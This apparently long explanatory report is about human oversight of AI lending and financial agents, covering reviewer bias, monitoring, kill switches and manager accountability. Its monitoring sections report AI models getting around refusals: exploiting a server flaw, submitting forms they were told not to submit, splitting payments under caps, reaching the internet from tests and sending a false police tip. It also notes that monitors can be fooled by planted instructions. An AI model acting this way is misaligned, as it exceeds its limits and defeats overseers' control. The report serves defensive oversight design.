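H is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when q is 50%. When q is 90%, H is about 0.47. A lender picks a threshold and treats every prediction with a higher H as uncertain. The lender can then hide an uncertain prediction and let the officer decide alone, or show it with a warning.

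Sargeant and colleagues argue that, in Britain, hiding uncertain predictions from the officer carries more legal risk than showing them with a warning. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with thin credit histories, so their applications would more often go through a slower and less consistent process. That could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can justify it. A warning keeps the process the same for everyone and gives the officer more information. It could still do harm if the model leans towards approval and the officer treats the warning as a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues present no experiment on whether warnings improve credit decisions, and they regard the question as open.

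The debt study supports a different improvement, giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly. Worledge and colleagues used quotations from the file because earlier experiments had found that explanations of an AI's reasoning can make people accept wrong answers. Students saved the most time on requirements where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. This approach suits questions such as whether a payslip supports the stated income. It will help less with judging whether a self-employed applicant's earnings are likely to last, because no page in the file contains the answer.

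A limit on caseload seems necessary, but the evidence for any particular number is weak. The students had ten minutes per case, while court staff average four, but the students also had a checklist, so their better results can't be attributed to the extra time alone. Longer reviews also cost more, since 30,000 cases a year take 2,000 hours at four minutes each and 5,000 hours at ten. A lender that can't afford the longer review would do better to have staff examine fewer cases properly than approve everything quickly.

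A lender can test whether review works by planting known errors among the real cases. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would need to see roughly 90 planted ones before the lender could measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. The lender must also mix in sound recommendations, or it will reward reviewers who reverse everything. Old loans with known outcomes can supply both, as they did in the savings-bank experiment. The lender must be able to remove planted errors before they affect a real applicant, and the errors should resemble the agent's actual mistakes.

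None of this helps if the reviewer can't act on what she finds. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes that a loan officer or risk manager should have the final say on each application and be able to pause the system if it shows systematic bias. This authority may not be enough if the lender judges staff by the number of files they close, because every reversal takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore says that overriding the AI should not hurt a reviewer's career. Sargeant and colleagues propose that the lender record whether the reviewer agreed with the AI and why. If only reversals need a written reason, agreeing is easier. These proposals are sensible, but the studies of bankers and law students did not test them.

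### Reviewers' own bias

A reviewer with real power can also use it unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 members of the public played applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality when predicting repayment, and a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

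Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either with help from the fair AI or the generic AI, or without AI. Bankers earned what one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The researchers told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account.

Professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, reviewers tended to favour men instead of women, so they did not filter out its bias. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Participants' stated preferences about applicants influenced their choices to the same extent whether they used the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI.

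Most participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment would have earned more by always following the AI, but even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic AI still influenced their choices, so a reviewer can give an AI too little weight overall and still adopt some of its bias. The experiment used a game and short profiles instead of loan files, which may have made the AI's grades easier to dismiss.

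In later interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the model and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes. For a lender, monitoring means checking the model and comparing staff overrides across groups of applicants, because lending can still be biased if staff overrule an unbiased model for some applicants and not others.

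### Dignity and appeal

Firms have reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside freedom from discrimination. An applicant may reasonably want someone to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no better than the model at predicting who will repay. This is a good reason to give applicants access to a person, but a weak reason to have staff routinely sign off on decisions, because an officer who approves a stack of refusals without reading them never hears from the applicants and can't explain the decisions to them.

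An appeal respects the applicant's dignity more than routine review does, and it can also be more accurate. A customer can show that an unpaid debt on her file belongs to someone else, which neither the model nor a reviewer could have determined from the file alone. People who appeal are also more likely than average to have been wrongly refused. If 25 of 100 appealed refusals were wrong, the reviewer from the earlier example would correct 10 of them and wrongly reverse about 4 correct refusals, even without new evidence from the applicants, and she should do better with it.

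Appeals can correct only the decisions that applicants challenge. The FCA's credit-card experiment showed that applicants are good at spotting wrong data about themselves but often miss flawed logic. Many will accept a refusal without asking why, and few borrowers in Los Angeles respond even to a lawsuit. A lender that waited for complaints would leave most wrongly refused applicants without a loan, so it also needs to review some refusals that nobody has challenged.

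## Monitoring agents that act continuously

A lender can have staff review its refusals, but some agents act too often for that. Suppose a bank's service agent answers questions, changes customers' details, refunds fees and records complaints, taking 200,000 actions a month in total. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 6,700 hours, which is full-time work for about 40 people. The household's savings agent takes perhaps ten actions a month, but the customer uses it so that she doesn't have to check them. In both cases, someone has to notice problems while the agent is running, stop the agent and repair the damage.

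### What to record

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a consultation draft in June 2026. The draft suggests that firms record an agent's intermediate steps as well as its results: its reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, the outcome, and how it judged that it had succeeded. In its reply to the draft, JPMorgan Chase wants firms to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software. If an AI service agent works through an employee's login, an investigator may never find out whether the agent or the employee refunded a fee.

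For the household's $15,000 transfer, the log would hold the balance, the rates the agent compared, the accounts it ruled out, the versions of the model and mandate, and the bank's confirmation. The rejected accounts may be the only evidence that a commission drove the choice. The agent's stated reasons help with diagnosis but are weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a bad choice. As with the mandate, the agent should not supply the facts in the log or be able to edit it.

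### Which signals should raise an alert

| Signal | Bank's service agent | Household's savings agent | Who needs the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access beyond the task | Opens files of customers who haven't contacted the bank | Reads her emails while comparing rates | Security staff |
| A new route after a refusal | Splits a $200 refund into four of $50 | Splits a bill in two to stay under the cap | Whoever can stop the agent |
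| A sudden change in volume | Refunds triple within an hour | Many customers' savings move to one new account provider | Duty staff at the bank or supplier |
| A missing result | Nobody answers a recorded complaint | A bill due tomorrow is still unpaid | Complaints team, or the customer |

AI models sometimes look for a way around a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, in which a model that can't finish its task works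 around the obstacle instead of stopping. One model got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to complete the calculations. Another had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

These cases come from tests and internal use, and Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal. They can't show how often a savings agent would behave this way. But a financial agent will regularly encounter refusals, and a program that checks each payment separately would miss a bill split into two payments. Monitoring therefore has to cover sequences of actions, especially those that follow a refusal.

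Detection can also take a long time. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and, according to them, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. In that time, the household's agent would have paid at least two rounds of bills.

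### What a random check can find

Alerts mostly catch problems that someone anticipated, so firms also check samples of ordinary actions. If the service agent gets 0.5% of its 200,000 actions a month wrong, it makes 1,000 errors. A random check of 300 actions would find 1.5 errors on average (300 × 0.005), but the chance of finding none is about 22% (0.995³⁰⁰).

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. The highest error rate r that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 correct actions in a row would occur only 5% of the time:

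(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 1%

Even if a check finds no errors, the agent could still be making about 2,000 a month. Lowering the estimated upper limit on its error rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks with no errors.

Sampling is also slow to reveal a new fault. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, three hundred checks a month, or ten a day, will find an error about every two days. In that time the agent makes more than 600 errors.

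These figures give every error equal weight, but a wrong answer about opening hours is a nuisance, whereas closing a fraud report by mistake could cost a customer her savings. Suppose that 2,000 of the 200,000 actions could do serious harm and that 2% of those, or 40, are wrong. A random sample of 300 would include about three of the 2,000 and have only a 6% chance of containing a serious error. If the bank uses 200 of its 300 checks on those 2,000 actions, it should find about four serious errors, and its chance of finding at least one rises to 98%.

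The bank then learns less about the rest of its actions. Even if staff find no errors in the other 100 checks, the error rate among the remaining 198,000 actions could be almost 3%, or nearly 6,000 errors. That may be tolerable if the errors are minor, so staff also need to check how the bank sorts its actions, since a conversation filed as a general question may contain a report of fraud. The bank must also estimate errors separately for each group. The sample deliberately over-represents risky actions, so applying its overall error rate to every action would be misleading. Four errors in 300 checks, for example, would suggest about 2,700 errors a month.

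### Measuring what happens to customers

An agent can take every step correctly and still leave a customer worse off. A borrower might ask the service agent three times for a later payment date and get three accurate answers without learning that the bank offers help to people in difficulty. The FSB draft says that monitoring an agent may mean regularly assessing its actions or their consequences as well as its output. The bank could monitor the service agent's consequences by counting customers who return within a week with the same problem, complaints the bank later upholds, and people who give up before reaching a member of staff.

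For the savings agent, useful measures include late bills, the lowest balance each month, and the interest earned compared with the best account the mandate allowed. A commission-paying account within the customer's mandate could cost her $22.50 a year, which she would hardly notice. Across 10,000 households, the same shortfall totals $225,000 a year, and a supplier that compares their accounts can see the pattern.

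Outcomes arrive late and depend on more than the agent. Complaints may rise, for example, because the bank raised its fees. To isolate the agent's effect, the bank could send a random share of similar requests to staff and compare the results with those of requests the agent handles. Someone also has to act on the findings, because monitoring alone doesn't fix problems; Hello Digit received complaints daily but failed to act on them.

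### A record that an investigator can replay

When an outcome looks wrong, an investigator needs to establish why the agent was able to act. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose separating the AI model, which suggests actions, from the authority to carry them out. Like the household's mandate, their design has ordinary code check each proposal before money moves. It also keeps a record from which another program can repeat the check:

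1. The agent writes a structured proposal, which includes the amount, the recipient, the payment method, the mandate and a named human owner.
2. A control program checks the proposal against the current policy, approvals and account data. It issues either a refusal or a single-use token, with a code for the reason.
3. The payment system verifies the token and carries out the action only if it matches the proposal exactly.
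4. The firm keeps the proposal, the policy version, the account data, the decision and the result. The same inputs and rules must produce the same decision again.

For a proposal I at time t, the payment system's test is:

Execute(I, t) = 1 if and only if Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and Unused(n) = 1

Here τ is the token, h(I) is a digital fingerprint of the proposal, t_exp is the token's expiry time and n is a number that the system accepts only once. If anyone changes the recipient after the check, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails.

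Gong and colleagues tested three designs on 48 constructed cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Thirty-six cases involved an attempt at an unauthorised action, such as reusing an old token. Eight were legitimate. In the other four, the payment was valid but the service it paid for never arrived.

| | Agent acts directly | Agent's own software checks the rules | Separate control program |
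|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions accepted (of 36) | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Legitimate actions accepted (of 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Undelivered services marked complete (of 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cases that a program could replay (of 48) | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The design that relied on the agent's own software let through prompt injections, outdated policies, reused approvals and payments altered after the check. The researchers wrote the test cases and all three designs, and used no live AI model. The zero result therefore shows that the mechanism worked as built, but it isn't an estimate of how many attacks a bank would stop.

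Replay repeats the control program's decision but not the model's reasoning, so it can show why the program allowed the $15,000 transfer but not why the agent chose that account. Gong and colleagues stress that replay shows only that a decision followed the policy, not that the policy was fair. An action that bypassed the control program leaves no record to replay, so the bank must compare its actual payments with the log to find any that were not recorded.

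Gong and colleagues examined 1,700 public blockchain transactions from addresses linked to x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services. In 1,193 of them, anyone could see the payer, recipient and amount, but the ledger alone could not show whether an institution had authorised the payment or whether the service had arrived.

### When AI monitors AI

An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. People can't watch all of these in real time, so the FSB draft expects that another AI agent may sometimes have to help monitor them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Software can check far more than a sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet from a misconfigured test. A random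 sample of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

An AI monitor can produce more alerts than staff can handle. Suppose a service agent takes 200,000 actions a month, 1,000 of them errors, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 2% of the correct actions. Staff receive 900 genuine alerts and 3,980 false ones. At three minutes each, the alerts take 244 hours a month to review. With so many alerts, more than four-fifths of them false, staff may well stop reading them carefully. The bank could reserve immediate alerts for serious actions and put the rest in a daily queue.

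The 100 errors that the monitor misses are harder to deal with. A second monitor that also misses 10% would leave only 10 of them if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, but all 100 if both use the same model and fail on the same cases. An agent and its monitor can also make the same mistake, because a model that misreads a savings account's terms when choosing an account may misread them again when checking the choice. A monitor that accepted bad work as often as GPT-4 did in the planning experiment would miss about 840 of the 1,000 errors.

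If the monitor and the agent use models from different developers, they should be less likely to make the same mistakes. But the models may have learned from similar data, so the bank has to test whether they fail on the same cases. Giving the monitor different information from the agent probably helps more. A monitor that reads the agent's summary misses whatever the summary leaves out, and one that reads the same web page as the agent can be misled by the same planted instructions. A monitor that compares the bank's own payment records with the mandate avoids both problems.

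Random human checks won't reveal much about a good monitor either. If reviewers checked 300 of the roughly 195,000 actions it passes, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of including any of the 100 errors it missed. The bank therefore needs to test the monitor with planted errors, as it does with human reviewers, and those tests should also include every real failure that customers report. The FSB draft leaves ultimate accountability with firms and individuals even where machines do most of the monitoring.

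### Stopping the agent

An alert protects customers only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent while it is working. The FSB draft would assign monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system, so that the monitoring is more objective. The bank needs a duty team that can switch off the service agent without asking the department that relies on it. A customer can stop her own household agent, but she sees only her own account, so the supplier needs staff who can respond to a fault that affects many customers.

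The service agent takes about 4.6 actions a minute. If a faulty update makes one action in ten wrong, the agent makes about 7 errors if staff stop it within 15 minutes, and about 330 if the alert goes unread for 12 hours overnight. A delay before large transfers matters more than a fast response for the household's agent, because it acts so rarely. A single payment could take the whole $15,000, and the customer can stop it only while it is waiting.

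Monitoring software can intervene before anyone reads its alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A bank could handle an agent's attempts to change security details the same way, although false alarms would delay some legitimate requests.

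The FSB draft uses "kill switch" for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. Stephen T, an individual who replied to the consultation, argued that firms should set a time limit for full deactivation. He said they must also end the agent's open sessions, cancel its credentials, its tools and any access it has passed to other agents, and rehearse the process. Otherwise, staff may turn off the agent's screen while it can still access accounts. He cited a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, in which 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk their institution was least prepared for.

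A complete shutdown can do harm. If the savings agent stops the day before the mortgage is due, nobody makes the payment. A partial stop could freeze transfers to savings and payments to new payees, let the five usual bills go through, and send the customer a list of what is due. If the fault is in bill payment, she has to take over completely. Gong and colleagues want firms to define the manual process in advance, including who may approve payments, because staff who improvise during an outage may bypass the controls.

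### Undoing what the agent has done

Some mistakes, such as a wrongly charged fee, are easy to reverse. Others cause further problems. After the household's agent breached the reserve, someone had to return the money, make the bounced mortgage payment again, dispute the charges and check that the lender had not reported a missed payment. A leaked bank statement can't be recalled, so safeguards against leaks have to apply before the agent acts.

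When the service agent makes a mistake, finding everyone affected may be harder than correcting one case. If an update made it refuse valid refunds, the bank has to find every refusal that version issued, including those that customers accepted without complaint. Staff or an ordinary program should make the corrections, since the faulty agent could repeat its mistake. Each unfinished correction needs an owner and a deadline. In the design by Gong and colleagues, the record of an unresolved problem shows how long it has been open, when to escalate it and who may write it off.

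People outside the firm may also need to know about the problem. On the day of Anthropic's October report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

### What supervisors expect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April. The blog post *Agent Risk Management* notes that the revision replaces earlier guidance and excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

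| | FSB | MAS | US bank regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary practices | Supervisory guidelines, in phases from October 2027 | Model-risk guidance, revised April 2026 |
| AI agents | Specific practices | Within scope, with a consultation on further guidance in 2027 | Out of scope |
| Monitoring | Steps, tool use and outcomes, with AI help where needed | A control that should match the level of risk | Ongoing monitoring and analysis of outcomes, for models in scope |
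| Stopping | Full or gradual kill switch | Consider limiting, suspending or replacing third-party AI if its risk is too high | No provision for agents |

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version of 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and to apply more intensive human oversight to higher-risk uses. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), states that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank should check more of an agent's actions after such a change, even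 if its record was previously good.

MAS expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses that lists the people accountable for each, and to consider a system's autonomy when assessing its risk (The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*). These expectations apply from October 2027. Requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle, including monitoring, follow a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

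Because of the American exclusion, banks have less specific guidance just as they are adopting agents. The guidance presumably still covers a conventional scoring model that a lending agent uses, but not the agent's decisions about when to run the model or what to do with the score. A bank could voluntarily apply the same monitoring methods to the whole agent. All three sets of expectations are for financial institutions, so they apply directly to the bank's service agent but may not apply to the supplier of the household's agent if it is a technology company.

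## What it takes for a manager to be accountable for an agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide requests for hardship help, such as a few months of lower payments for a customer who has lost work. An outside company provides the agent's underlying model and updates it. In the four weeks after the update, the agent wrongly refuses 400 customers. No employee made any of those decisions, yet the bank has assured its regulator that a human remains accountable. At a minimum, someone at the bank must explain the refusals and make sure the bank corrects them. It is harder to decide whether anyone deserves blame.

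### When someone deserves blame

Accounts of responsibility usually require that a person knew, or should have known, what could go wrong and had some control over it. In a firm, the person also needs the authority to use that control, because an engineer who can switch off an agent may not have permission to do so. Accountability adds the duty to answer for the outcome. A bank can create that duty by naming a manager on a form, but that doesn't give her an understanding of how the agent works or the power to stop it.

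In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave a "responsibility gap", because neither the maker nor the operator can predict their behavior well enough to deserve blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four such gaps. The table applies them to the hardship case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hardship case |
|---|---|---|
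| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | The provider knew about the update but not the bank's hardship rules; the bank knew the rules but not the update |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to those it affected | Staff can't tell a customer why the agent refused her |
| Public accountability | An explanation that the public or its officials can demand | The regulator can't establish how the refusals came about |
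| Active responsibility | People who know and accept a duty to prevent harm | Nobody had the job of testing updates |

The bank could close the active responsibility gap by assigning a named employee to test updates, and better records would narrow both accountability gaps. A culpability gap could still remain, because careful people sometimes fail to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no new law or technical tool could close all four gaps by itself. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that neither theories based on explaining a system's decisions nor those based on controlling it have won much consensus among philosophers.

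### Meaningful human control

The control-based approach has had more influence on designers. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it in 2018 from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains. *Meaningful human control* (2021) gives its two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the people and the AI, taken together as one system, respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
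- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or works with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, abilities and possible effects.

Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The hardship agent could satisfy it unattended if it granted help to customers who couldn't afford their payments. If the update made the agent treat one-off receipts, such as tax refunds, as regular income, it would refuse help to people who had no wages, and its decisions would no longer track what customers could afford.

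The condition doesn't specify whose reasons should count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow its users' immediate aims perfectly while failing their more distant ones. An agent told to clear requests quickly and limit the bank's losses might do both by refusing more people, even though the bank's hardship policy exists to help them. The paper also discusses an argument that the reasons must be good ones, not just whatever motivates the people in charge. On that view, an agent that faithfully carried out a manager's wish to discourage hardship requests would still not be under meaningful human control.

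Tracing fails in many firms because no one person understands enough to do it. According to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, firms typically spread accountability for AI, and the knowledge and data needed to oversee it, across departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk. In the hardship case, an engineer might know that the model had changed but not why a tax refund isn't income, while a debt specialist might know the reverse. Even someone who understands both can't be accountable for the agent if only another department can stop it.

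### The person nearest the failure

When responsibility is unclear, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argued that accounts of pilot error gave too little weight to automation, which had left the crew few chances to practise the skills they suddenly needed.

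The bank in the hardship case has an obvious candidate for this role. Suppose one employee reviewed a small sample of the refusals, reading only the agent's summaries, and approved 40 of the 400 that were wrong. Only her initials would be on those 40 files.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a practical test. If a person lacked the authority to stop the action, access to the relevant information, tools to change the outcome or time to intervene, she was responsible because she was nearby, not because she had control. The firm can give her what she lacks or move the responsibility to someone who already has it. A written duty to supervise doesn't give her control. The same work cites interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, which found gaps between how drivers expected the car to behave and how it did, and that drivers followed the operating rules inconsistently.

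### How the UK Senior Managers Regime works

Britain tries to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. Its Senior Managers Regime puts named people in charge of the main parts of a financial firm, and works like this:

1. The firm divides its business among its senior managers and describes each person's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities. A regulator must approve each manager.
2. Each manager must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area. They may delegate, and Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, stress that the regime has never required them to perform every activity personally.
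3. If something goes wrong, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that activity at the time, and that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.
4. If the regulator proves its case, it can fine the manager, censure them publicly or ban them from such work.

The 400 wrong refusals would therefore not be enough to punish anyone. The regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament had legislated to make managers prove that they had taken them, but dropped that requirement in 2016 before it took effect.

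Regulators can also enforce separate conduct rules, one of which requires managers to delegate to an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. An agent isn't a person, and a manager can't interview it or rely on its professional reputation, so testing has to replace references and qualifications.

The nearest precedent for the hardship case involves ordinary software. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a supplier owned by TSB's parent company, which caused serious disruption. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier adequately, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He could be held responsible without having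 predicted the particular faults.

### Where the regime comes under pressure

Mills concludes that the regime works well when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, but that oversight is harder when the human is only an approver. When the human is an observer, as in the hardship case, he expects firms to struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control. The manager is still formally accountable but finds it harder to exercise that accountability. A manager can ask an employee why they made a bad decision with an AI's help, but when an agent acts alone, the manager can only examine its limits, its records and the results. The model may also have changed since anyone last checked it.

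No firm that responded to Mills argued for a different accountability model, but many wanted clearer guidance on what "reasonable steps" means. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, also asked for a clearer definition of "meaningful oversight", Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*. The industry agreed less on what form the guidance should take. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some members saw value in non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

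Firms have an interest in getting guidance, because it shows their managers how to stay out of trouble without adding new duties. Their request is still reasonable, since a manager can't easily follow a standard that nobody has explained. But detailed guidance could become a checklist that a manager can complete without learning whether the agent works. Mills also hopes that future models will be less opaque and that better testing tools will make reasonable steps easier to take. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes an aim, shared with regulators, to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability "robust".

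### What the FCA has published since July 2026

The FCA has since published guidance on managers' duties, but no new rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the FCA explain what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices with 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples create no new requirements and leave each firm to judge what is proportionate.

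The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They must understand the AI well enough to question what they are told, but don't need to master the technical details. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* reports that the FCA had earlier consulted on making one senior manager responsible for AI. Leaving responsibility with the managers of each business area makes more sense for the hardship agent, because the head of lending is better placed than a head of AI to know how a wrong refusal affects a customer.

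Some of the poor practices resemble the hardship case. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, and then had no clear way to raise problems when risks emerged. Others did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. In a speech on the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses.

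On 24 November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on what it expects of firms and technology companies. Senior managers share their firm's responsibility for an outside provider's agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

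Six days earlier, BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) had complained that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. That seems a little harsh, because managers now know which subjects the FCA will ask about. But they still have to judge how many tests are enough and how quickly they must be able to stop an agent.

Most firms may have some time to work this out. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Mills finds the regime still works well for that use.

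### Supervision duties in the United States

American brokers have duties similar to the British ones. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to assign each registered employee to a supervisor, put supervisory procedures in writing and run a system reasonably designed to secure compliance. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also punish an individual who fails to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably have prevented the breach, and she followed them and had no reason to think that others were not following them.

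This law concerns the supervision of "another person". If an agent recommended unsuitable investments and no employee had broken the law, the firm would still have to answer for a weak supervisory system, but the case against an individual supervisor would be less clear.

The rules for American banks are further from the British approach. Regulators don't require a bank to put a named manager, approved by them for the role, in charge of every business area. They can fine officers who take part in violations. To ban someone from banking, they must show misconduct with harmful effects or personal gain, and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's soundness. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a ban and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices, which had led staff to open accounts without customers' consent.

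That standard suits deliberate or persistent misconduct better than a manager's failure to ask about a model update. A US bank remains responsible for work it gives to outside providers, so it couldn't blame the model company for the 400 refusals. But hardship help is often voluntary in the United States, so the refusals might not break a rule.

### Who could have prevented the 400 refusals

Suppose that in the British version of the hardship case, the agent decides 1,000 requests a week and usually refuses 200, all correctly. After the update, it refuses 300 a week, 100 of them wrongly. FCA rules require lenders to treat customers in financial difficulty with forbearance, so the bank has probably broken a rule. Who was responsible for preventing this depends on what each person could have known and done.

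| | Could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager for lending | That an outside company could change the model, and that refusals had risen by half | Required tests of updates, set an alert and given staff the power to stop the agent |
| Reviewing employee | What the agent's summaries showed | Reversed individual refusals and reported a pattern, if the bank let her |
| Model provider | That it had changed the model, and how the new version did in its own tests | Given notice and kept the old version available while the bank tested the new one |

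The senior manager had the best opportunities to catch the mistakes early. The bank could keep 200 past requests with known correct answers and run them through every new version. The update affects one request in ten, so the test would reveal about 20 new mistakes before any customer was harmed. If the provider might change the model without notice, the bank could run the same test every night.

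A simple count would also have caught the problem. If each request has a 20% chance of refusal, the usual random variation (the standard deviation) in a week's refusals is:

√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 13

A rise from 200 to 300 refusals is almost eight standard deviations, so chance could not plausibly explain it. With 200 requests each working day, the bank would expect about 80 refusals in two days and would see about 120, which is five standard deviations too many. Stopping the agent then would have spared about 360 of the 400 customers. Real requests vary more than this calculation assumes, because a local factory might close or a new group of customers might apply. The alert therefore gives someone a reason to open the files, but it can't prove that the agent is wrong.

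The reviewing employee had fewer opportunities to catch the error. She checked 30 refusals a week, of which about 10 were wrong, but each summary stated that the customer had enough income. Only the bank statements would have revealed the error. If she had seen them and caught 40% of the wrong refusals, like the reviewer in the earlier loan example, she would have reversed about four a week where she normally reversed none. That increase would have been a useful warning if she could report it to someone who could stop the agent. If the bank gave her only the summaries, she did her job as the bank designed it, and the design was at fault.

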